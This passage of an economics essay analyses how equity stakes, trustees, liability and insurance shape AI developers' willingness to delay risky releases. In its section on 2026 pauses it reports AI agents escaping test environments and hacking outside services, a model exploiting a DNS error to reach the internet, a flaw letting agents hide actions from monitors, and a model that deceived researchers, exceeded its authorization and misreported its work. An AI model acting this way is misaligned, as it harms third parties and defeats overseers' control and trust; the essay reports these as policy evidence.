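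The theory supports part of the argument. In the original release example, the owners gain 35 on average while outsiders lose 100. A sole owner would refuse the release only if they weighted outsiders' losses more than 35 percent as heavily as their own. A trustee with no shares has no gain to give up, so they would oppose the release if they cared even slightly about outsiders. But like the salaried employee in that example, a trustee loses nothing by approving it.

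Weiss doubts that formal control gives such people much power in practice. A company depends on whoever supplies its money, computing and knowledge, and these suppliers can pressure directors who hold all the necessary votes. Even people who want only what is best for society may give way if they think the company will otherwise fail and leave the field to others.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that a board with the undisputed right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. It did not directly test a safety decision, because the board had complained of Altman's lack of candor, not of a particular dangerous release.

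If the Trust's directors at Anthropic wanted to delay a model by six months, the founders could point out that the company owed about $35 billion for computing over that period. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes to cast against a delay, but Anthropic could not easily operate without their machines. The Trust's formal power might therefore matter less when the company's survival seems to depend on going ahead than when a decision costs little, such as adding a few weeks of testing.

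Weiss also has doubts about competence. A company can release a dangerous model because its leaders want the money, or because nobody understands the danger. Independent trustees and directors help with the first problem but may be less able than the founders to deal with the second, since they know less about the technology and depend on the company's staff for information. Thezvi similarly argues that the Trust looks suited to overseeing a company but not to judging AI safety. The founders include some of the field's leading researchers, but they also have the largest stakes.

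Profit caps have a similar weakness, according to Weiss, because large technology companies often invest in AI to gain cloud customers or early access to the models, rather than a return on their shares. As part of the 2025 reorganization, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. A cap on the return on Microsoft's shares would not have limited that revenue.

Weiss also doesn't think public benefit corporations add much, because directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it benefits shareholders in the long run. He worries that unusual structures will scare away the investors and skilled staff that responsible developers need.

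Anthropic's listing gives little support to that worry, at least for the most successful companies. Investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share the company first proposed, even though they had read that its mission might reduce their returns. They may simply have been eager to own a company growing so fast. But the price also fits Weiss's main argument, since investors who did not expect the Trust to block a profitable release would have had no reason to ask for a discount.

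## Employees' shares and their judgement of risk

Directors and trustees depend on the company's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Nearly all of those staff own shares or expect to, and many could lose more from a fall in the share price than they would earn in decades of salary.

### How employees come to own shares

New employees are usually promised equity that becomes theirs in stages, a process called *vesting*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes the schedule common in technology companies, in which a quarter vests after one year and the rest gradually over the next three. An employee granted 20,000 shares would receive the first 5,000 after twelve months, and none if they left after eleven. Krishna Rao's options at Anthropic follow this schedule, according to Financial Express.

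Some employees receive *restricted stock units*, which turn into shares as they vest, and others receive options. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* puts the average strike price of Anthropic's outstanding options at $2.91, compared with an offer price of $83. With a strike price that low, the holders, like Rao, have nearly the same incentives as shareholders.

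Equity can grow from less than half of an employee's pay to almost all of it. Exame's *De US$ 1 milhão a US$ 23 milhões* (2025) gives the example of a senior software engineer who joined Anthropic in mid-2024 on $571,000 a year, including about $250,000 in shares, or $1 million in shares over four years. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* reports that options on $1 million of Anthropic stock granted in 2024 had become, on average, about $66 million of stock by the time the company listed. If the engineer's shares grew at that rate, the engineer earned about $321,000 in cash and $16.5 million in shares for each year of work, so equity made up 98 percent of the total.

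People who joined later have gained much less, but their cash pay is high. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

At the offer price, Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of equity, or $44 million each on average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 96 percent of them held more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Another firm, Sacra, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees held more than $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company value. International Business Times notes that both estimates come from models, since Anthropic does not disclose what each employee owns.

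Before a company goes public, its employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that Anthropic's 2025 buyback let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. A second sale in April 2026 was far larger, at about $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

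OpenAI has not listed its shares, but its staff have still sold them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and that about 75 of them each sold the maximum of $30 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said in court that he owns shares worth roughly $30 billion, although Sam Altman owns none. Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money in 2026 buying more shares from staff.

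Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports results early in 2027. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days to sell. An employee who finds a serious flaw in a model therefore can't rush to sell before the public learns of it.

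The early sales may also make employees more willing to take risks. Someone with no other savings who sells 10 percent of their shares has 11 in cash for every 100 left in shares. In the release example, a founder with logarithmic utility preferred to release the model once they had about 3 in cash for every 100 in shares, so an employee with the same attitude to risk would also prefer to release it. This holds even if the employee pays half the cash in tax, which leaves about 5.5.

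### What it costs to say no

The proposal is to pay risk evaluators in cash because the people who judge whether a model is safe to release own equity that will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models. If an objection lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, an evaluator with the average $44 million in shares would lose $2.2 million, or more than five years of a $400,000 salary, while an evaluator with only a salary would lose nothing directly.

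Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, discussed this problem publicly when critics asked why he would accept equity. He said shares could lead an employee to a bad decision in two ways. They might bias the employee's beliefs about the danger, or the employee might see the danger clearly and still put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's.

In the release example, releasing the model benefits society only if the chance of an accident is below about 4.3 percent, but benefits the owners if it is below one in three. Suppose the true chance is 10 percent. A biased evaluator who wants what is best for society might read the test results too optimistically, conclude that the chance is 3 percent and recommend the release. An evaluator with a conflict of interest might correctly conclude that the chance is 10 percent and recommend the release anyway, because they expect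 their shares to rise.

These two errors call for different remedies. A rule against any release with more than a 4 percent chance of an accident would stop the evaluator who honestly reported 10 percent, but not the one who sincerely believed the chance was 3 percent. An independent team that repeated the tests might correct the second evaluator's biased estimate, but the first evaluator's estimate would need no correction. Paying employees in cash instead of shares would weaken the cause of both errors. The mortgage managers who kept buying homes before the 2008 crisis appear to have believed in the boom they were profiting from, which suggests that bias deserves at least as much attention as the first error.

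Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wanted to be able to give money away, support a family and choose his later work freely. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

He was less sure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, safety work would pay far less than work on making models more capable. Researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to avoid it. Cash of equal value would solve this in principle, but an engineer who had taken $1 million in cash instead of options in 2024 would have missed out on about $65 million. An evaluator who expects the share price to keep rising will see even a fair exchange as a pay cut.

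Anthropic could afford to pay its risk evaluators generously, because few of its employees evaluate risk. Paying 100 evaluators an extra $1 million each per year would cost $100 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the cash and short-term investments the company held at the end of June 2026. But changing future pay would not affect the shares that experienced evaluators already own.

### Whether one person's shares matter

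Another Anthropic employee replied that his equity barely affected his decisions. He did not recall thinking of it when arguing for steps that would cost the company money, and he said that someone driven by money would put more effort into avoiding tax. He thought that his friends, his colleagues and the status of the job distorted his views far more. Critics answered that people often don't notice what influences them, which is true but makes his claim hard for either side to test.

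Even a small bias can matter if everyone shares it. Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a dangerous model is safe, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it. A majority will approve it 5.8 percent of the time. If owning shares raises one reviewer's chance of error to 30 percent, the majority's chance rises only to 7.3 percent. If all five own shares and are equally affected, it rises to 16.3 percent. An employee may be right that giving up their own equity would change little, but a company that paid all its reviewers in cash would wrongly approve far fewer dangerous models.

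Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares protects them from a falling share price, but it does not make them independent, because they still need their jobs. Carlsmith noted that someone on a salary may keep quiet for fear of annoying their employer. An evaluator with unvested shares has more to fear, since dismissal would cost them those shares as well as their salary.

Another defense of equity is that it makes objections more convincing. Colleagues may listen more closely to someone who says that a delay will hurt everyone's shares, including their own. They may also trust an evaluator they see as one of them. This is a reasonable point about objections, but equity makes approvals less convincing. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and an evaluator paid in cash objects to 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones. An evaluator with shares, who is more reluctant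 to object, objects to 60 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the safe ones.

| Evaluator | Chance the model is dangerous after an objection | Chance the model is dangerous after an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in cash | 82% | 11% |
| Holds shares | 92% | 30% |

An objection from an evaluator who holds shares is stronger evidence of danger than one from an evaluator paid in cash, but the shareholder's approval is much weaker evidence of safety. If a mistaken approval can do far more harm than a mistaken delay, the company should prefer the evaluator paid in cash. Supporters of cash pay also argue that a decision about safety shouldn't depend on how much the evaluator gave up to raise the alarm. Companies don't always meet that standard, so the case for paying evaluators in shares has some merit.

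### Shares promised to charity

Many Anthropic employees say that their shares will do good. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* describes how the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Employees hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one for each. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company could add about $53 billion.

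The table shows what happens to vested shares worth 100 if the employee pledges as much as the scheme allows.

| | Employee keeps | Charities receive | Total that depends on the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hired later, pledges a quarter | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Hired before May 17, 2024, pledges half | 50 | 200 | 250 |

If the share price falls by 10 percent, an early employee who made the pledge loses $5 instead of $10 for every $100 of shares they held before pledging, but the charities lose $20. The pledge therefore weakens the employee's interest in the share price only if they value a dollar for charity at less than 25 cents of their own money. For later hires, the threshold is 50 cents. Employees who value charity above their threshold have more reason to want the price to rise than they did before the pledge.

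A charitable purpose might still lead to better decisions. Someone who gives money to prevent malaria presumably also cares about the people an AI accident would hurt, and if they counted those losses in full, they would refuse the release in the example. But a charitable purpose helps less with bias than with a conflict of interest, because the prospect of saving thousands of lives may be an even stronger motive than a new house for believing that a model is safe.

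The employee who doubted that his equity influenced him pointed out that his colleagues' charitable pledges are worth far more than his own and would go to similar causes. He would want Anthropic to succeed for the sake of those causes even if he owned no shares. This weakens the case for asking one person to give up their shares, but also means an evaluator paid entirely in cash could care about billions of dollars that depend on the share price.

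The same problem could affect people outside the company. UA.News reports that much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and to organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A research group that hopes for gifts of Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest when it criticizes Anthropic's models.

The value of a gift of shares depends on the share price until the charity has received and sold them. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

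### Careful people in a careless company

A company could risk a catastrophe for money even if nobody who works there would. Bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it financially, since both leave its shares worthless. If it had to choose between a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy and a 5 percent chance of destroying the world, the second would be better for it financially, though every employee would prefer the first. An online essay about AI companies suggests several ways a company might end up acting on this financial interest even if nobody in charge is malicious.

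A company that never looks for careful people when hiring will tend to attract those who think the danger is small. Anthropic tries to hire people who take the danger seriously. Fore reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. But candidates can easily guess the right answer, and some reportedly pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

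Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay. Hill's chief executive said that Anthropic had lost very few staff because people knew what leaving would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian report of a CNN interview. Such shares keep careful people in the company, where they may do some good, but also discourage them from threatening to resign.

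Even employees who are willing to object may achieve nothing unless others join them. For example, 100 engineers might all think a release is too dangerous, at a company that could immediately replace up to 20 of them. An engineer who refuses alone loses their job and unvested shares, and the release goes ahead. If 21 refuse together, the release stops. Each may keep working because they expect the others to, much as a company keeps racing because it expects its rivals to race.

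Employees can overcome this problem. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and they got him back. At the time, they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board may explain their protest just as well, but it did not require them to act against their financial interests.

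Information can also get lost between teams, even when each is careful with the part it can see. Those who test a model's hacking skills might approve a worrying result because they expect the monitoring team to catch any misuse. The monitoring team might accept a weak system because it believes the model is not good enough at hacking to get around it.

Finally, employees may believe that a cautious decision would only let a less responsible company take the market. Staff at several rival developers seem to believe this, and although some of them may be right, they can't all work for the most responsible developer.

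An OpenAI employee who responded to the essay gave a simpler explanation. He thought most people in any large company have no strong views about where its technology is heading and care more about their pay, their families and whether they enjoy the work. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size each year, which made it hard to keep a common culture. In his experience, people who worried about extinction mostly left because they felt sidelined, not because the company fired them. His account and the essay's could both be true, but neither measures how much each cause matters.

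### Employees who spoke out

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and it could cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Vested equity is supposed to belong to the employee, so people who wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI after leaving risked losing what they had already earned. After the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the provision and released most former employees from their agreements not to criticize it.

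Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, had refused to sign while the threat was still in place. He estimated that the equity he was risking made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Losing it would have hurt him far more than it would have hurt a colleague with the same shares and $10 million in the bank. By giving employees money outside the company, the share sales described earlier may therefore make them less afraid of gambling with the value of their remaining shares, but also better able to afford to resign or object.

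Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after working there for four months. His first shares would have vested after six months, according to Axios. When he announced his resignation, he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Two more months could have been worth a lot to Coxon. A new employee's four-year grant of stock units worth $1 million at the price in Anthropic's April share sale would be worth $3.2 million at the November offer price, and the eighth that vested after six months would be worth about $400,000. Coxon's own grant may have been larger or smaller.

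He kept a stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. News that damaged only Anthropic might help those shares, while strict regulation of all AI companies would probably hurt them. His warning was about the whole industry, so it seems more likely to have cost him money than to have made him any. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, which someone trying to help a rival would be unlikely to say.

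In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. Many of them presumably held equity, so owning shares does not stop people from expressing concern. But signing a letter with a thousand others is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, since the signatories keep their jobs and their shares. A slowdown that bound every developer might not hurt shareholders. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the labs are collectively better off when a common rule slows them all.

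These cases do not show how many people stayed silent. If ten employees resign in public, outsiders cannot tell whether only those ten had serious concerns or whether another 990 did too but stayed silent to protect their shares. Those who speak may also care less about money than their colleagues do, or have more of it. Such cases are even less useful for detecting bias, because someone who believes a model is safe because they own shares has no concerns to raise.

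Researchers could learn more about whether equity affects employees' judgement of risk by comparing evaluators who saw the same test results but owned different amounts. Anthropic's growth has created such differences, largely by accident. A $1 million stock grant at the June 2025 option price of $2.38 a share would have grown to about $35 million at the offer price, while a $1 million grant at the April 2026 price would have grown to $3.2 million. If evaluators with older grants regularly judged the same models to be safer than evaluators with newer grants did, their shares would be one likely reason, though their longer experience of the company's models might be another.

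## What developers did when caution was costly

By the reasoning so far, people with nearly everything they own in one company should be reluctant to gamble with it. Anthropic's founders are close to that position, while OpenAI's chief executive owns no shares in his company. In 2026 both companies faced decisions in which caution would mean losing time, money or ground to a rival.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

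Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company should have before it trains or releases more powerful models. It included a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in a February 2026 update. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy meant the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

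The change cost Anthropic no sales, and it removed a promise that could have become very expensive to keep. It follows the logic of the race models, in which a company that stops alone falls behind without removing the danger. But if every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader would ever have to pause, and in a close race nobody would, however dangerous their AI systems had become.

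Anthropic took a similar position eight months later in the prospectus for its share listing. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic announced in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. According to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

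### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

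A second concern was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. It played no part in the attack, but early tests suggested that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slow the development of one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

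After the two-week pause, OpenAI resumed training on a smaller scale and with tighter controls. It restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

Some of the costs continued after the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

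The second pause began on September 20, after a research model exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

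OpenAI now trains its frontier models on saved copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI was still defending the practice in mid-November.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas a common rule in Gan's model delayed three racing labs by 51 months. The length of a pause also doesn't show how much danger it removed. On October 22, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organizations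 had not verified this.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to launch an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It canceled the launch over safety concerns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

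OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an October release, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on the planned date. In the meantime they could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that OpenAI released a cheaper model on October 26. So OpenAI gave up a few weeks of the extra income from an improved model.

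OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, described the pauses and the canceled model as part of a policy of pacing the company's work, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases. Holding the model back protected outsiders, but it also protected OpenAI's business, because an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work would first harm the customers who use it.

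### Whether safety helps sales

Caution may not be a sacrifice for a developer if it wins customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that companies want to buy, because businesses value trust and reliability. Amodei also argued that because Anthropic sells to businesses, it isn't tempted to make its products addictive, as a company that depends on advertising would be.

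Kahn found some support for this among customers. An executive at the software company Salesforce said that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it toward Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Menlo Ventures estimated from a survey that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter, though Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI disputes the figures. But Kahn writes that Claude won business customers largely by performing better at their tasks, especially coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose it for the quality of its code.

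The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether customers chose mainly on safety. OpenAI's agents had just hacked several outside services, so Anthropic should have gained ground if they did. Instead, thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, and points to users' dislike of several Claude models and to how impressive Astra was. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 percent in three months, and its own break-ins may have erased its safety advantage. Even so, customers seem to have cared more about what the models could do than about safety.

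Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Their preference gives Anthropic a reason to work on reliability, but little reason to delay a model that clients are eager to use.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports critics' view that speed will always be rewarded more than safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment. Some customers may also switch to cheaper models that anyone can download. The article appeared on September 22, two days after OpenAI says its second pause began. The money at stake did not prevent that pause, though it may help explain why it was short.

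### Four reasons to slow down

A developer whose agents have just hacked another company might slow down to protect its own value, satisfy regulators, prepare for a share listing or protect outsiders. Considering harm that nobody would trace to the developer helps tell these motives apart.

Suppose a developer finds two flaws in a model. Each would do 100 units of harm to outsiders and cost 20 units to fix. Victims could trace the first flaw to the developer, which would then lose 60 units in lawsuits and canceled contracts. They could never trace the second. A developer that cares only about its own value fixes only the first flaw. A developer that weighs outsiders' losses more than a fifth as heavily as its own fixes both. Outsiders who see only the first repair can't tell which kind of developer made it.

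The public might blame the whole industry for the second flaw, a danger that Anthropic describes in its prospectus. If five developers each lost 12 as a result, the developer with the flaw would still save money by not fixing it.

| Motive | When a developer should slow down | Reason to prevent harm that nobody would trace to it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the company's value | When an incident could frighten customers or investors | None |
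| Satisfying regulators | When officials might investigate or impose rules | Only if an inspection might reveal the flaw |
| Preparing for a listing | Before the company sells its shares | Only if it would have to disclose the flaw to investors |
| Protecting outsiders | Whenever the expected harm is large enough | The same as for any other harm |

The events of July fit the first motive. OpenAI's agents had caused an outage on an internal server by July 4, according to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The security team blocked one of the agents' routes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. The two-week pause came only after agents had attacked other companies. But OpenAI's staff may not have understood in early July how serious the problem was. If so, they changed their behavior because of new information rather than publicity.

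The September pause fits less well, because OpenAI says it stopped training in response to an escape that outsiders did not yet know about. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement, which gives the date as September 20. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead connects the pause with earlier incidents involving US government websites. And after July, OpenAI could expect any further escape to become public eventually.

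OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of them might never have discovered the activity or known who was responsible, so this case comes closest to testing how a developer handles harm that can't be traced to it. Telling them exposed OpenAI to complaints and claims, which a company concerned only with its own value would normally avoid. However, outside reviewers were already examining its systems, and hiding the incidents could have harmed the company more if they later came to light.

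AI models that help build their successors would be a harder test of developers' caution. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". If such a flaw caused an accident several generations later, investigators might never trace it to the release where it began. A developer that wanted to protect outsiders would still have as much reason to slow this work as any other work. Yet on thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

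Regulators' influence is hard to judge. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, and Mills notes that President Trump was promising not to slow AI down. But the government could also act abruptly. On June 12 it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Developers could reasonably want to act first to avoid such an order. As itbb points out, an ordered suspension looks much like a voluntary pause from the outside, so a gap in a company's releases is weak evidence of restraint.

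A share listing could encourage caution or discourage it. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed to go public, and another accident would have alarmed investors. But Mills describes pressure on them to justify their valuations with ever better models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. That would give Anthropic a reason to look less cautious, and thezvi thinks it understates in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so its pauses were not simply preparation for a sale in 2026. If Anthropic was careful only because of its listing, it should become less careful now that the sale is over, but its shares have traded only since November 19, so it is too early to tell.

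Leaders at both companies have expressed concern for outsiders. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". Such statements are easy to make, but itbb argues that in the spring of 2026 one of Anthropic's safety positions came at "a real and continuing price" to the company. If so, the large stakes held by Anthropic's founders did not stop them from accepting a loss.

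### Why these cases cannot isolate ownership

The year's decisions at two companies are weak evidence that large stakes make people bolder. OpenAI twice stopped training and canceled a release, while Anthropic, whose founders have far more at stake than OpenAI's chief executive, weakened its promise to pause. But one company would probably look more cautious than the other even if ownership made no difference, and half the time it would be the one whose leader owned less.

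OpenAI also had more reason to stop than the other companies, because its agents carried out the attack that drew the most attention. A developer that prevents such accidents would have fewer occasions to pause, so it might look less careful. And OpenAI does have financial stakes, since its foundation, president and staff all own shares.

The leaders of the two companies also differ. Kahn notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much over safety. If they now act more carefully than OpenAI's leaders, those concerns could be the reason, and if they act less carefully, competition might have outweighed the concerns.

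Comparing one company with itself at different times removes some of these differences, but it doesn't help here because OpenAI had nearly the same owners when it resumed testing on about July 5 and when it paused training within weeks. A change in ownership therefore cannot explain the change in behavior.

The studies of bankers had better evidence because state laws left similar bankers with different amounts to lose. No comparable event has changed the leaders' stakes at some AI developers but not at similar ones. Researchers also see mainly the decisions that developers choose to announce. They would not know if a founder quietly canceled a dangerous training run to protect their shares, or quietly approved one.

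## Ways to change what developers stand to lose

The New England bankers took more risks when new laws reduced how much they could lose. To make AI developers more cautious, lawmakers could make their owners or executives lose more when an accident hurts outsiders. They could also limit how much developers can gain from taking risks, or stop them from benefiting from moving faster than their rivals.

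### Liability

In the release example, owners would wait if they had to pay for at least 350 of the 1,000 in external harm. The amount they expect to pay depends on the company's assets and on what victims can prove. Victims usually have to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused their loss. This is hard to prove when even the developer can't explain why a model acted as it did.

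Suppose the company could pay, but victims would win only one case in three. The owners would expect to pay 333 after an accident, which is slightly too little to make them wait. Now suppose the law presumed that the model caused the harm unless the developer could show otherwise, and victims won half their cases as a result. The owners would then expect to pay 500 and would wait.

The European Commission proposed such a presumption for AI in 2022 but dropped the proposal in 2025. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. In technically complex cases, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into could not use them.

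A reform could also move liability from the businesses that use a model to the company that built it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers wrong legal advice about canceling a booking. The developer and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training, and each agency negotiates its fee with the developer.

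In this model, moving existing liability to the developer changes neither the amount of safety training nor anyone's profit. Suppose accidents cost an agency 10 a year, and a new law makes the developer pay 6 of that. The agency can then pay 6 more for the AI model, and the developer raises its price by that amount. Training that halved the number of accidents would save the two companies a combined 5 a year with or without the new law.

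In Tsoy's model, liability for harm that nobody previously had to pay for makes safety training more valuable, but it also makes AI less profitable, so businesses use less AI and have less reason to improve it. The incentive to invest in safety depends on the profit margin multiplied by the accident costs that training could prevent. The table shows three cases.

| | Margin | Preventable accident costs | Product |
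|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new liability | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| New liability, half of it preventable | 75 | 15 | 1,125 |
| New liability, mostly unavoidable | 50 | 11 | 550 |

New liability works best where the developer can reduce accidents. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training, not catastrophes. For a dangerous release that nobody can yet make safe, less use of AI may be the result society wants.

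### Compulsory insurance

A court cannot collect 350 from a company that an accident has left worthless. Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by making owners pay before any accident. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent, fairly priced insurance for 350 of harm costs 35, which equals the owners' expected gain from the release. Insuring all 1,000 of harm costs 100 and turns that gain into an expected loss of 65, the same as society's.

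These figures hold only if the owners pay the premium with new money. If the company paid the 35 out of its existing 100, it would be spending money that an accident would have destroyed anyway. The owners would then still gain 3.5 on average, and the law would have to require cover for about 390 to remove that gain.

The premium must also depend on what the company does. The table compares premiums charged only for a release with premiums charged whatever the company decides.

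| | Owners' result from waiting | Owners' average result from releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | +35 | Release |
| 35, charged only for a release | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 35, charged either way | −35 | 0 | Release |
| 100, charged only for a release | 0 | −65 | Wait |
| 100, charged either way | −100 | −65 | Release |

A flat premium may persuade the owners to leave the AI business, but if they stay, they still do better by releasing.

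Flat premiums can make a rich company more dangerous. The company worth 1,000 in the earlier example would wait to release its model because it would have to pay the victims of an accident. If an insurer paid them instead, and charged the same premium whether or not the company waited, the owners would risk losing only the 100 in company value that an accident destroys. They would again expect to gain 35 and would release the model. Economists call this loss of caution *moral hazard*.

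Insurers try to limit moral hazard with deductibles, inspections and safety conditions. In the earlier testing example, owners whose losses were capped spent 2.9 on testing, when 9.7 would have been best for society. If an insurer covered the full 1,000 and lowered its premium in line with how much testing reduced the danger, the owners would spend 9.7. They would still spend only 2.9 if the premium didn't depend on testing.

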